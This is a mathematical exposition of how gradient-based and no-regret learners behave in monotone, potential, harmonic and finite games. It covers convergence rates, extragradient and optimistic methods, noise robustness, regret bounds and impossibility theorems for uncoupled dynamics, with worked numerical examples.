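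Write z = x(t) − x* for the current error. The two properties give

‖x(t + 1) − x*‖² ≤ ‖z − η(F(x(t)) − F(x*))‖²
= ‖z‖² − 2η⟨F(x(t)) − F(x*), z⟩ + η²‖F(x(t)) − F(x*)‖².

In a strongly monotone game, the inner product is at least m‖z‖². If F also changes by at most L times the distance between two joint actions, the last term is at most η²L²‖z‖². Therefore

‖x(t + 1) − x*‖² ≤ (1 − 2ηm + η²L²)‖x(t) − x*‖².

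The factor in brackets is below 1 whenever η is below 2m/L², so the error shrinks geometrically. The bound is tightest at η = m/L², where the factor is 1 − m²/L². Reducing the distance by a factor of R then takes at most about 2(L²/m²) ln R rounds. Chasnov and colleagues prove the same bound for players without constraints who start close enough to a stable equilibrium, even if the game is not monotone farther away.

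In the two-firm market, m = 1 and L = 3. If the firms start at (2, 0) and use step 1/3, their first gradients are 1 and −1, so firm 1 cuts its output by 1/3 and firm 2 raises its output by the same amount. The next joint actions are (1.67, 0.33), (1.44, 0.56) and (1.30, 0.70). Total output stays at 2, and the distance to (1, 1) shrinks by a factor of 2/3 each round. After ten rounds the outputs are about 1.02 and 0.98.

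The step 1/3 is larger than 2m/L² = 2/9, so the proof above does not cover it. The step still works because the game Jacobian is symmetric. Each step multiplies an error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ by |1 − ηλ|, so any step below 2/L, or 2/3 here, is safe. When the Jacobian has a turning part, the general bound can be exact. For J = [1, 2; −2, 1], where m = 1 and L² = 5, each unconstrained step multiplies the squared distance to equilibrium by 1 − 2η + 5η². This factor is 0.8 for a step of 0.2 and 1.25 for a step of 0.5, so players who take the larger step spiral outwards.

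### Shrinking steps and noisy gradients

For the step 1/(mt) that Wang and colleagues use, the proof does not need the constant L, only a bound G on the size of each player's gradient. Let D_t be the squared distance to equilibrium in round t. Expanding the square as before, but bounding the last term by η²NG², gives

D_{t+1} ≤ (1 − 2/t) D_t + NG²/(m²t²).

Wang and colleagues finish by induction. Their induction step fails at t = 1, where 1 − 2/t is negative and multiplying by it reverses the inequality, but the result is still correct. One way to repair the proof is to multiply both sides by t(t − 1):

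t(t − 1) D_{t+1} ≤ (t − 1)(t − 2) D_t + NG²(t − 1)/(m²t).

The left side is the first term on the right with t replaced by t + 1, so summing the inequalities over rounds 1 to T cancels the intermediate terms and leaves T(T − 1) D_{T+1} ≤ (T − 1) NG²/m². After T updates, the squared distance is therefore at most NG²/(m²T), which is of order N/T.

This is much slower than a geometric rate, and it also depends on knowing m. If the two firms overestimate m as 4 and use the step 1/(4t) starting from (2, 0), about 15% of the initial error remains after 1,000 rounds. From the same start, a constant step of 1/3 leaves less than 2% after ten rounds.

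Shrinking steps are useful when players see their gradients with random errors. Suppose the error in each firm's gradient is independent, averages zero and has standard deviation 0.3. With a constant step of 1/3, the firms approach (1, 1) quickly but then jitter around it at a root-mean-square distance of about 0.17. A step of 1/30 reduces this distance to about 0.05, but the approach takes about twelve times as long. With the step 1/(mt), the expected squared distance still falls in proportion to 1/T, because the noise only adds its variance to G² in the proof.

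### Players who circle

Without strong monotonicity the rule can fail completely, as it does in the circling game with costs C_1 = xy and C_2 = −xy. Player 1's gradient is y and player 2's is −x, so one round of play replaces (x, y) with (x − ηy, y + ηx). The new squared distance from the equilibrium, (0, 0), is

(x − ηy)² + (y + ηx)² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²).

Every round multiplies the players' distance from the equilibrium by √(1 + η²). With a step size η of 0.1, this factor is only about 1.005, and the players take about 63 rounds to circle the equilibrium once. After 1,000 rounds, however, they are about 145 times as far from it as when they started.

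Shrinking the step slows the drift but never reverses it. With a step of 1/t, the distance levels off at about 1.9 times its starting value, and the players keep circling, ever more slowly. Bounding the actions does not help either. If both players must choose numbers between −1 and 1 and use a step of 0.1, they spiral out until they hit the edges, then keep following a loop that touches all four sides.

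Shugart and Altschuler (2025), in *Negative Stepsizes Make Gradient-Descent-Ascent Converge*, prove that plain gradient steps fail to converge on every unconstrained game of this bilinear kind if the steps are equal for both players, constant over time, or never negative. They then find schedules that do converge, in which player 1 takes a step of h and player 2 a step of −h in one round, and they swap in the next. Each pair of rounds multiplies the distance to equilibrium by exactly 1 − h². This is useful for computing an equilibrium but hard to see as a description of self-interested learning, because each player has to step in the direction that increases its own cost every second round, and the two have to agree on whose turn it is.

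### Why the average can still converge

When the players circle an equilibrium, the mean of their actions may still approach it. Keep both actions between −1 and 1, and write x̄ and ȳ for the averages over T rounds. The players' costs always cancel, so their total cost is zero. In hindsight, player 1's best fixed action would have cost −T|ȳ|, and player 2's would have cost −T|x̄|. The sum of the two regrets is therefore

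Reg_1 + Reg_2 = T(|x̄| + |ȳ|).

If both players have no regret, the average must converge to (0, 0).

The argument extends to every monotone game with bounded action sets. For projected gradient play with step η and any fixed joint action y, the standard regret calculation bounds the average of ⟨F(x(t)), x(t) − y⟩ over T rounds by D²/(2ηT) + ηG²/2, where D is the diameter of the joint action set and G now bounds the size of F. With η proportional to 1/√T, this bound is of order 1/√T. Monotonicity implies that ⟨F(y), x(t) − y⟩ is at most ⟨F(x(t)), x(t) − y⟩, so the same bound holds for ⟨F(y), x̄ − y⟩. In the limit, ⟨F(y), y − x̄⟩ is non-negative for every y. Choosing y a tiny step from x̄ towards any other joint action then gives the gradient test at x̄.

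How close the average gets to the equilibrium depends on the step size. In the circling game without bounds, 1,000 steps of 0.1 from (1, 0) leave the average about 1.4 from the equilibrium, farther away than the starting point. With steps of 1/√1000, or about 0.03, the average ends only about 0.02 away, although the latest action is still 1.65 away.

Singh, Kearns and Mansour (2000) proved an early result of this type in *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in General-Sum Games*, for two-player games in which each player has two moves and may randomise. They showed that if both players adjust their strategies in small gradient steps, either the strategies converge to a Nash equilibrium or the players' average payoffs converge to the payoffs of a Nash equilibrium.

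### Extragradient and optimistic gradient

The circling players go wrong because each responds to where the other is now, and by the time the response takes effect the other has moved. G. M. Korpelevich's extragradient method (1976) corrects this by looking one step ahead. The players first compute a trial point, then go back to where they started and take the step using the gradient at the trial point:

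x' = P(x(t) − ηF(x(t))),
x(t + 1) = P(x(t) − ηF(x')).

Suppose the players in the circling game start at (1, 0) and use a step of 0.1. The joint gradient is (0, −1), so the trial point is (1, 0.1). The joint gradient there is (0.1, −1), and applying it to the original point gives (0.99, 0.1), which is 0.995 from the equilibrium. A plain gradient step would have ended at the trial point, which is 1.005 from the equilibrium.

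In this game, the gradient at the trial point has a small component towards the equilibrium. With step size η, that component reduces the squared distance to the equilibrium by a fraction 2η², while the overshoot adds back a fraction η² + η⁴. Each extragradient step therefore multiplies the distance by √(1 − η² + η⁴), and 1,000 steps with η = 0.1 reduce it to about 0.7% of its initial value.

Extragradient fits awkwardly with repeated play. The players can see the gradient at the trial point only by playing it, so every step takes two rounds. All players also have to know whether the current round is a trial. L. D. Popov's optimistic gradient method (1980) uses one round per step. Without constraints, its update is

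x(t + 1) = x(t) − η(2F(x(t)) − F(x(t − 1))).

The bracket equals the current gradient plus its latest change, so each player acts on a guess at its next gradient. The guess needs only the player's own last two gradients. On the circling game, the method does about as well as extragradient while using half the feedback.

| Rule, with step 0.1 from distance 1 | Rounds of feedback | Distance after 1,000 steps |
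| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient play | 1,000 | 145 |
| Extragradient | 2,000 | 0.0069 |
| Optimistic gradient | 1,000 | 0.0063 |

### How fast the latest actions converge

Researchers knew for decades that the latest actions under extragradient and optimistic gradient converge to an equilibrium in monotone games, but not how fast. *Tight Last-Iterate Convergence of the Extragradient and the Optimistic Gradient Descent-Ascent Algorithm* (Cai, Oikonomou and Zheng, 2022) established the rate for any convex action sets. With a constant step below 1/L for extragradient, or below 1/(2L) for optimistic gradient, the error after T steps is of order 1/√T.

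Their error measure is the gap function,

Gap(x) = max ⟨F(x), x − y⟩, over all joint actions y within a distance D of x.

If D is at least the diameter of the action sets, the gap has a direct meaning for the players. Each cost is convex in the player's own action, so no player can gain more than Gap(x) by switching. The extragradient bound is

Gap(x(T)) ≤ 3D‖x(0) − x*‖ / (η √(1 − η²L²) √T).

The proof uses a second measure, the tangent residual, which is the length of the part of −F(x) that the constraints do not block. In the interior it is the length of F(x). At (0.8, 0.8) in the market with the regulator's cap, the cap blocks every move the firms want to make, so the tangent residual is zero. The gap is at most D times the tangent residual.

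An older result shows that each extragradient step reduces the squared distance to equilibrium by at least (1 − η²L²) times the squared distance between x(t) and the trial point. The total reduction cannot exceed the initial squared distance, so in at least one of the first T steps the trial point is close to x(t). The tangent residual after that step is of order 1/√T.

The second part, and the new one, is that the tangent residual never increases, so the latest action is at least as good as that earlier one. Without constraints this takes only a few lines. Let a, b and c be the joint gradients at x(t), at the trial point and at x(t + 1). Then

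‖a‖² − ‖c‖² = 2⟨a − c, b⟩ + ‖b − a‖² − ‖b − c‖².

The first term on the right is non-negative by monotonicity, because x(t) − x(t + 1) = ηb. The sum of the other two terms is also non-negative, because the trial point and x(t + 1) are η‖b − a‖ apart, so ‖b − c‖ is at most ηL‖b − a‖. For the constrained case, Cai and colleagues first found a proof by computer search that involved a polynomial identity in 27 variables, and they later simplified it.

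The 1/√T bound is slower than the geometric convergence in the circling game because it must hold for every monotone game with the same L, including games in which the players hardly affect each other. For example, if the costs are 0.316xy and −0.316xy, the players cover only about 40% of the distance to equilibrium in 1,000 extragradient steps of size 0.1. For any T, there is a coupling weak enough to make progress this slow over T steps, leaving an error of order 1/√T, so the rate cannot be improved for these two methods.

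Other methods that use the same gradients can converge faster. *Anchored* methods add a pull towards the starting point that fades over time. Their tangent residual falls in proportion to 1/T, which *Accelerated and Stable Convergence with Anchored Generalized Optimistic Method* (2026) cites as the best possible order. Such a method is better for someone who only wants to compute an equilibrium, as Cai and colleagues say, but they study the simpler rules because these are more plausible models of how players behave.

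Convergence is geometric again when the game has more structure. *The Harder Path* (2026) notes that extragradient converges geometrically in strongly monotone games. In two-player zero-sum finite games, optimistic gradient also converges geometrically, but the rate depends on the payoff matrix and can be extremely slow.

Similar results hold for harmonic games, which are finite games where, whenever one player wants to move to some joint action, another wants to move away from it. Every finite game splits into a potential part and a harmonic part, much as the game Jacobian splits into S and A. Zhou, Dong and Wang (2025) prove in *Pointwise Convergence in Games with Conflicting Interest* that optimistic methods converge to the set of Nash equilibria in harmonic games and in several classes of zero-sum games. The methods still converge if players depart from the rule, as long as the departures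 have a finite sum. *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games* (2026) adds geometric convergence rates for harmonic games.

### Playing the average

The average action often converges when the latest action does not. But if every player plays its running average, each observes its gradient at the averaged joint action instead of at the point where its learning rule requires it.

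Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, found a way round this for games in which each player's payoff is linear in its own strategy and linear in the joint strategy of its opponents. Each player runs any learning rule privately, producing actions x_i(1), x_i(2) and so on, but in round t plays their mean. Suppose it then sees the gradient ḡ_i(t). By linearity, this is the mean of the gradients that the private joint actions would have produced, so the player can recover the latest one:

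g_i(t) = t ḡ_i(t) − (g_i(1) + … + g_i(t − 1)).

Player i passes g_i(t) to its private rule, which behaves exactly as if the players had played their private actions. In the circling game, player 1's gradient is player 2's action. Suppose player 2's private actions are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4. Player 1 sees the averages 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, and in round 3 it computes 3 × 0.4 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.4, which is player 2's private action in that round. The players don't need to communicate or know each other's costs.

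The conversion works for all games with this linear structure, but it yields Nash equilibria only when the private rule's average converges to one. That covers two-player zero-sum games and zero-sum polymatrix games, in which each player plays a separate matrix game against each neighbour and all payoffs sum to zero. The private rule in the main result is optimistic multiplicative weights, which gives a move more probability the better it has done so far and counts the latest round twice. Without the conversion, the latest play of this rule can converge arbitrarily slowly in zero-sum games. With it, the players are within order (log d)/T of equilibrium in every round T, where d is the largest number of moves any player has. Earlier methods with the same 1/T rate had bounds that grew polynomially in d.

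Cai and colleagues say that their reduction does not extend to games with general concave payoffs. The recovery step needs only that each gradient be a linear function of the joint action plus a constant, so it would also work in the two-firm market. It fails when demand is curved, because the gradient at an average is no longer the average of the gradients. Every player also has to use the conversion. As protection against players who do not, Cai and colleagues suggest that a player track its own regret and switch to a standard no-regret rule if that regret grows faster than it should.

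### Which equilibria survive noise

Players who see noisy gradients and keep a constant step never settle exactly at (1, 1) in the two-firm market. *Multi-agent learning under uncertainty* (Lotidis, Mertikopoulos and colleagues, 2025) compares the effects of persistent noise in different monotone games, modelling play in continuous time with random shocks of size σ. In a strongly monotone example whose joint gradient is (x, y), the mean squared distance from equilibrium settles at σ², so play stays concentrated nearby. In the circling game, the noise destroys the regular cycle. The mean squared distance grows in proportion to time, and the expected time to get closer to equilibrium than the starting point is infinite.

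Their second paper that year, *Robust Equilibria in Continuous Games*, identifies the equilibria that noise does not disturb. An equilibrium is robust if it remains an equilibrium after any sufficiently small change to the players' gradients. Robust equilibria occur only at corners of the action sets, where every feasible move raises the mover's cost at a rate bounded away from zero. With the regulator's cap, (0.8, 0.8) is robust because both gradients are −0.6 and stay negative after a small change, but without the cap, (1, 1) is not robust because any shift in the gradients moves the equilibrium.

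The paper studies "follow the regularized leader", a family of rules in which a player adds up all the gradients it has seen and chooses its action from the total. With noisy gradients and a small constant step, players who start near a robust equilibrium converge to it with high probability. The probability of converging to an interior equilibrium is zero.

Adding up the gradients matters because projected gradient play can fail to settle even at a robust equilibrium. Suppose a firm at the cap has a gradient of −0.6 but observes it with an error of +1 or −1, each equally likely. Half the time it sees +0.4 and cuts its output, so it never settles. If the firm instead acts on the running total, that total falls by about 0.6 a round, while the accumulated error grows only like the square root of the number of rounds, so the firm eventually stays at the cap for good.

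*The impact of uncertainty on regularized learning in games* (Cauvin, Legacci and Mertikopoulos, 2025) proves that, in finite games with persistent noise, this family of rules can converge only to pure Nash equilibria, in which no player randomises. Under such noise, play therefore cannot converge in rock-paper-scissors, which has no pure equilibrium.

### Potential games

Potential games need no look-ahead or averaging, because the players' separate updates add up to one projected gradient step on the potential Φ. With the same constant L as before, each step satisfies

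Φ(x(t + 1)) ≤ Φ(x(t)) − (1/η − L/2)‖x(t + 1) − x(t)‖².

If η is below 2/L, the potential Φ falls whenever any player moves, even if the game is not monotone. If Φ is convex and η is at most 1/L, then after T steps the potential at the players' latest actions is within ‖x(0) − x*‖²/(2ηT) of its minimum. If the game is also strongly monotone, a step of 1/L multiplies the distance to equilibrium by at most 1 − m/L each round. When m/L is 0.1, this factor is 0.9, compared with 0.995 from the general bound for games whose Jacobian is not symmetric.

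The players' own costs can rise while the potential falls. When the two firms move from (0.75, 0.75) to (1, 1), the potential drops from about −2.81 to −3, but each firm's cost rises from −1.125 to −1.

In the earlier game with costs ½x_i² + 2x_1x_2, whose potential is not convex, a small difference in the starting point can change the outcome. With a step of 0.2, players who start at (0.3, 0.2) reach (1, −1) after 17 rounds, while players who start at (0.2, 0.3) reach (−1, 1).

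## What low regret guarantees, and the limits on independent learners

The convergence results for gradient play assume that every player follows the same rule. But a player that takes projected gradient steps is guaranteed that its regret, measured on its own costs, grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds, whatever the other players do.

### A bound that holds against anyone

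Take one player and write x_t for its action in round t, g_t for the gradient it sees and u for any fixed action it could have played instead. The expansion from the convergence proof gives

‖x_{t+1} − u‖² ≤ ‖x_t − u‖² − 2η g_t·(x_t − u) + η²‖g_t‖².

Because the player's cost is convex in its own action, playing x_t instead of u costs it at most g_t·(x_t − u) more in that round. Rearranging and summing over T rounds cancels the intermediate distances and leaves

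Reg_i ≤ D²/(2η) + ηG²T/2,

where D is the diameter of the player's action set and G bounds the size of its gradient. The best step, η = D/(G√T), gives Reg_i ≤ DG√T. In the two-firm market D = 3 and G = 6, so each firm's regret is at most 18√T, or 0.18 per round after 10,000 rounds.

Martin Zinkevich published this bound in 2003. The proof does not depend on where the gradients come from, so the bound holds whether the rival follows the same rule, chooses its output at random or tries to hurt the firm.

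Against arbitrary convex costs, no learning rule can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than √T. Suppose that in each round a player picks a number x between −1 and 1, and a fair coin flip then sets the cost to x or −x. The player's expected total cost is zero whatever it picks. The better of the two endpoints in hindsight has a total cost of about −0.8√T on average, so the player's expected regret is about 0.8√T.

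Curvature helps. If the player's cost has curvature at least β in its own action, each round's inequality gains the term −(β/2)‖x_t − u‖². With the step size 1/(βt), these extra terms cancel the distance terms completely, which leaves

Reg_i ≤ (G²/2β)(1 + ln T).

Each firm's cost has curvature 2, so the total regret after 10,000 rounds is at most 92, compared with 1,800 under the general bound.

### How far a no-regret record can be from equilibrium

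When every player has low regret, the empirical distribution of play is an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium. The error is the largest average regret of any player, which for gradient descent is of order 1/√T after T rounds. This holds in every convex game, but the guarantee can be weak.

Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road every day. Driver i keeps left with probability p_i and can also pay a pointless toll q_i of up to 0.25. Its cost is the probability that the two pick different sides, plus the toll:

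C_i = p_1(1 − p_2) + p_2(1 − p_1) + q_i.

The cost is linear in the driver's own choices, so the game is convex, and neither driver pays a toll in any Nash equilibrium. Suppose both drivers keep left on odd days and right on even days, and both pay the full toll every day. Each pays 0.25 a day. A driver who always kept to one side and paid no toll would have met the other on the wrong side half the time, at a cost of 0.5 a day. Both drivers therefore have negative regret, and their record of play is a coarse correlated equilibrium, even though both make the obvious mistake of paying the toll every day. *Adaptive Learning in Continuous Games* (2021) points out that coarse correlated equilibria can fail the most basic tests of rational play.

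Gradient descent would not stay in this pattern, because the slope of the cost in q_i is always 1 and the toll would soon drop to zero. But low regret alone does not rule the pattern out. A driver could follow the daily script while its regret stays below 1 and switch to gradient descent if its regret ever goes higher. That rule has regret of order √T against any opponent, and two drivers who share the script never leave it. So proving that players with no regret reach Nash equilibrium in all convex games requires a further assumption about their learning rules or the costs.

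### Socially concave games

*On the convergence of regret minimization dynamics in concave games* (Even-Dar, Mansour and Nadav, 2009) proves that if every player in a socially concave game has no regret, the average joint action approaches Nash equilibrium and each player's average cost approaches its equilibrium cost. This holds whatever learning rules the players use. Stated for costs, a game is socially concave if some weighted sum Σ α_i C_i, with positive weights that add up to 1, is convex in the joint action, and each player's cost is concave in the other players' actions when its own action is fixed.

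The proof is short. Let x̄ be the average joint action over T rounds and let u be any action of player i. By the second condition, C_i(u, x̄_-i) is at least the average over the rounds of C_i(u, x_-i(t)), which is at least player i's average cost minus Reg_i/T. By the first condition, the weighted sum of the costs at x̄ is at most the weighted sum of the players' average costs. Subtracting gives

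Σ_i α_i [C_i(x̄) − min_u C_i(u, x̄_-i)] ≤ Σ_i α_i Reg_i/T.

Each bracket is the most that player i could gain by leaving x̄. None of the brackets is negative, so player i can gain at most the right-hand side divided by α_i.

The two-firm market qualifies with equal weights, because a firm's cost is linear in its rival's output and the joint cost Q² − 3Q is convex. This is why alternating between (2, 0) and (0, 2), which has zero regret over any even number of rounds, averages exactly to the equilibrium (1, 1). If both firms use the step 1/(2t) for 10,000 rounds, neither can gain more than 0.02 by deviating from the average outputs. The drivers' game fails the first condition because of the product p_1p_2.

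A calculation with second derivatives shows that every smooth socially concave game is monotone once the players' costs are weighted by α_i. The average of gradient play already converges in monotone games of this kind, but in socially concave games the result holds for every no-regret rule. It does not extend to rules with high regret, such as repeated best replies, which Even-Dar and colleagues note can diverge in linear quantity competition. With four firms, for example, each round of best replies multiplies the error in total output by −1.5 until the firms reach their capacity limits.

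A designer can sometimes choose whether a game is in the class. Madmon, Pipano and colleagues (2024), in *On the Convergence of No-Regret Dynamics in Information Retrieval Games*, study publishers who adjust their documents to rank higher in a search engine while staying close to their original content. The engine gives each publisher a share of the audience proportional to g(d), where d is the distance between its document and what users want, and g is a decreasing function that the engine chooses. The shares add to 1, so the first condition holds. Madmon and colleagues prove that every game of this kind is socially concave if g is concave. If g is not concave, some choice of publishers and user needs produces a game that is not even convex, so the guarantee no longer applies.

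### One rule for both jobs

In a strongly monotone game with constant m, each player's cost has curvature at least m in its own action, which follows from applying the definition to two joint actions that differ only in that player's part. A player using the step size 1/(mt) therefore keeps its regret at order log T whatever the other players do. If all players use this step size, they also converge to equilibrium at order 1/T. *Adaptive, Doubly Optimal No-Regret Learning in Strongly Monotone and Exp-Concave Games* calls this "double optimality" because no rule can improve the order of either rate.

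A player can work out its own curvature but not m. Knowing its own curvature is enough to guarantee low regret, but not fast convergence. Suppose two players choose numbers between −1 and 1, with costs ½x_i² − 0.9x_1x_2. Each player's own curvature is 1, but m is only 0.1. If both start at 1 and use step size 1/t, about 47% of their initial distance from the equilibrium remains after 1,000 rounds and about 24% after a million.

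The same paper gives a rule, AdaOGD, that does not need m. In every round, each player tosses a biased coin, which lands heads with probability 1/ln(T + 10), and counts the tosses until the first head. Its step in round t is √(1 + M)/(t + 1), where M is its largest count so far. Because M keeps growing, the step eventually exceeds 1/(mt) however small m is. But M grows slowly enough that its expected value stays below 100 in a run of 10,000 rounds, so the steps are typically no more than ten times 1/t. A player with strongly convex costs has expected regret of order log²T whatever the other players do. If all players use the rule in a strongly monotone game, their expected squared distance to equilibrium is of order (log³T)/T.

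This result requires players to know the number of rounds T in advance to set the coin. The bound on the distance also contains the factor exp(1/(4m² ln(T + 10))). For T = 10,000, this factor is about 15 when m is 0.1 but more than 10¹³ when m is 0.03. The guarantee is therefore useful only if the game is not too close to losing strong monotonicity.

A natural application is a shop that orders perishable stock every day, buying at c and selling at p. It sees its sales but not the customers it turns away, so it cannot calculate what a small order cost it in lost sales. It can still calculate the slope of its cost, because one more unit would have wasted c if there was stock left over and earned p − c if the shop sold out. It could not use a rule that requires the curvature of its expected cost, because that depends on the unknown distribution of demand.

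### Constant regret when everyone uses the same rule

The bounds so far hold even against hostile opponents, but regret can be far lower when all players use the same well-behaved rule. When the two firms start at (2, 0) and use a constant step of 1/3, each firm's regret after T rounds is exactly S²/(4T), where S = 3(1 − (2/3)^T). It never exceeds 0.4 and shrinks towards zero because the firms converge to equilibrium quickly. *Adaptive Learning in Continuous Games* proves more generally that, in a class of games that includes all monotone games, regret stays bounded and play converges to Nash equilibrium if all players use one of its adaptive optimistic rules.

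Play need not converge in general finite games, so the argument has to be different. A player's payoffs change only when the others change their strategies. If everyone moves gradually, last round's payoffs are a good prediction of the next round's, and an optimistic rule acts on that prediction. Its regret is at most a constant, plus a term for changes in the player's payoffs, minus a term for changes in the player's own strategy. Because the payoff changes come from the other players' movement, adding the bounds for all players lets the negative terms cancel the positive ones if the steps are small enough, which leaves the sum of regrets bounded by a constant. *Fast Convergence of Regularized Learning in Games* (2015) used this idea to reduce each player's regret from order √T to order T^{1/4}. A bounded sum does not by itself bound each player's regret, because one player's regret can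 be very negative while another's is large.

Later work reduced T^{1/4} to powers of log T, and in 2026 three groups removed the dependence on T. Two of them use predictions that draw on more past rounds the more players there are, and their bounds grow like n³ or n²¹ with the number of players n. Soleymani and Piliouras (2026), in *Multiplicative Optimism for Constant Regret in Games*, need only the previous round. In their rule, a player tracks how much more each move would have earned in total than its actual play. It gives more weight to moves with a larger total, then scales each weight up or down according to how the move did in the last round. If every player uses the rule, each player's regret satisfies

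Reg_i ≤ 96√n (2 + ln d) for every T,

where d is the largest number of moves any player has.

The theorem assumes a fixed finite game with payoffs between 0 and 1. All players choose their mixed strategies simultaneously, then see the exact expected payoff of each of their moves, including those they did not make. They all use the learning rate 1/(32√n), so they need to know the number of players, n. A safeguard lowers the learning rate if the observed payoffs are not as expected, which keeps regret at order √T against players who do not follow the same method.

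The constants matter in games with few rounds. With two players and ten available moves each, the bound is about 584. The classical bound for a standard no-regret rule, √(T ln d / 2), is lower than that until about 300,000 rounds.

For general convex action sets, an optimistic rule from 2022 has regret of order log T. Tao and Zheng (2026), in *Optimal Alternating Regret for Online Learning and Games*, study two players who take turns, so each knows the other's latest action when it moves. In each round, they score a player on the sum of the last cost function, which it has seen, and the next, which it has not. Under this measure, their rule has regret of at most 8 ln d when the player chooses probabilities over d moves. On a general convex set the regret grows like log T, and they prove that no rule can avoid this growth, even on a disc. Their lower bound is for costs picked by an adversary,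 so two cooperative learners might still do better.

Constant regret means the record of play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria at rate 1/T instead of 1/√T. It does not bring the players any closer to Nash equilibrium in games like the drivers' game, where that set also contains many distributions that are not Nash equilibria.

### No uncoupled rule works in every game

Randomised play in a finite game is a convex game, so an impossibility theorem for finite games is also one for convex games. *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) proves the best-known such theorem. It considers players who move continuously by uncoupled rules, where each player's velocity is a smooth function of the current joint strategy and that player's own payoff function. No such rule can, in every game with a unique equilibrium, both converge to the equilibrium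 and make it linearly stable, meaning that the matrix of derivatives of the players' velocities there has only eigenvalues with negative real parts.

The counterexample has three players in a ring, with two moves each. Player i wants to choose a different move from its successor, player i + 1 (player 1 for player 3). It earns a_i if it plays the first move and its successor plays the second, 1 if it is the other way round, and 0 if they match. Let x_i be the probability that player i plays its first move. Player i is willing to randomise only if x_{i+1} = a_i/(1 + a_i), so in the unique equilibrium each player's probability depends on its predecessor's payoffs and not on its own.

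When all a_i equal 1, the equilibrium is (½, ½, ½). Changing only a_3 moves player 1's equilibrium probability to a_3/(1 + a_3) and leaves the other two at ½. The rule has to leave player 1 at rest at this new point. But player 1's own payoffs have not changed, so an uncoupled rule moves it exactly as it would in the original game. Player 1 therefore also stays still in the original game whenever the other two are at ½ and x_1 is anywhere near ½, so the derivative of its speed with respect to its own position is zero. The same argument applies to the other players, so every diagonal entry of the derivative matrix is zero, and so is its trace. Since the trace is the sum of the eigenvalues, they cannot all have negative real parts.

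Under gradient play in the original game, player i moves at speed 1 − 2x_{i+1}. The eigenvalues of this system are −2 and 1 ± 1.73i. The complex pair has a positive real part, so the players spiral away from the equilibrium.

The obstacle remains even when players do not have to randomise. Hart and Mas-Colell give a second example in which two players choose points in a disc and player i's cost is ‖x_i − φ(x_j)‖², which is strongly convex in x_i. Near the centre φ(z) = 2z, so each player wants to be twice as far from the centre as the other. Nearer the edge φ also rotates z, so the centre is the only equilibrium.

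Uncoupledness again ties down the rule. Player i's rival might have had a cost that makes it stay at some fixed point x_j. The rule must then take player i to 2x_j, and it must do the same in the original game. If the actions were single numbers, the derivative matrix at the centre would therefore be [j_1, −2j_1; −2j_2, j_2] with j_1 and j_2 negative. Its determinant is −3j_1j_2, which is negative, so one eigenvalue is positive. The four-by-four matrix for the disc also has an eigenvalue with positive real part. (The example needs a disc because, on an interval, a continuous φ that doubles small numbers always creates other equilibria.)

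The argument restricts only what players know, and does not assume that they try to lower their costs or behave rationally. It is consistent with the convergence results for monotone games because those results cover a special family of games, and a player who knows that the game belongs to this family already knows something about the other players' costs. *Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning* (Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong, 2026) describes the other players' payoffs as a hidden parameter that controls which strategy each player should choose, and extends the argument to players whose strategies are quantum states.

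### Searching at random, and how long it takes

Players who can randomise their search and remember past rounds can avoid the limit set by the theorem. Hart and Mas-Colell's *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* showed that in games with a pure equilibrium, uncoupled players who experiment at random and recall the last two periods reach such an equilibrium with probability 1. According to Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong, recalling only the current period is not enough in general. Other rules of this type bring play close to equilibrium in every finite game.

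These rules are close to exhaustive search, and *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* (Babichenko and Rubinstein, 2016) proves that uncoupled rules cannot avoid being slow. In an uncoupled process, each player starts out knowing only its own payoffs, and the players communicate only through their moves. A rule that converged quickly would therefore give a way to find an equilibrium with little communication, and for some fixed approximation error, this is impossible. With two players who have N moves each, the number of rounds must grow at least like some power of N. With n players who have two moves each, it must grow exponentially in n, even if a small fraction of the players may end up playing badly. These bounds also hold for randomized rules, and unlike the PPAD-hardness results, they do not rest on any unproved assumption about computation.

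### Rules that know everything

Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022), in *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, dropped the requirement that rules be uncoupled. They allowed any deterministic rule that makes the next joint strategy a continuous function of the current one alone, even if the rule uses everyone's payoffs. They found a two-player game, a variant of rock-paper-scissors, in which no such rule converges, in the sense they define, to the Nash equilibria.

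The equilibria of this game form a closed loop of six segments in the four-dimensional space of joint strategies. If every path led into the loop and play never left it, the motion would, roughly speaking, shrink a space without holes onto a loop, which no continuous motion can do, just as a drumskin cannot shrink onto its rim without tearing. So play must also be able to remain forever at other joint strategies, including a rest point that is not an equilibrium. Milionis and colleagues also show that for a set of games of positive measure, no rule converges even to approximate equilibria with an error of up to about 0.09, when payoffs lie between 0 and 1.

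The theorem counts a learning rule as convergent only if its chain recurrent points are exactly the Nash equilibria. A point is chain recurrent if play that starts there can return to it with the help of arbitrarily small nudges. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) explains that, under this definition, every equilibrium must be a rest point. Some function of the joint strategy must also fall along every path outside the equilibria and take the same value at all equilibria in one connected piece. A rule that moves in a straight line to one chosen equilibrium reaches an equilibrium from every starting point, and it fails the test only because it moves players off the other equilibria in the loop. The theorem therefore does not show that play must fail to reach an equilibrium.

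The game is also degenerate, meaning that its payoffs contain coincidences that almost no games have. In non-degenerate games, rules that pass the stricter test exist, but Biggar and colleagues argue that the real obstacle is computing them. One such rule moves players straight toward one equilibrium. If players could compute their direction efficiently, a single calculation would give a line that contains an equilibrium. Biggar and colleagues show how to find an equilibrium on a given line in polynomial time, so the two steps together would solve a PPAD-complete problem efficiently, and P would equal PPAD.

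They analyse a second family of convergent rules, which divides the space into regions with one equilibrium each, and show that computing these rules efficiently would imply NP = RP, meaning that every problem in NP would have a fast randomised algorithm. More generally, if a convergent rule and a function that decreases along its paths were both easy to compute, PPAD would equal CLS, the class of problems that continuous local search can solve, which researchers believe is smaller.

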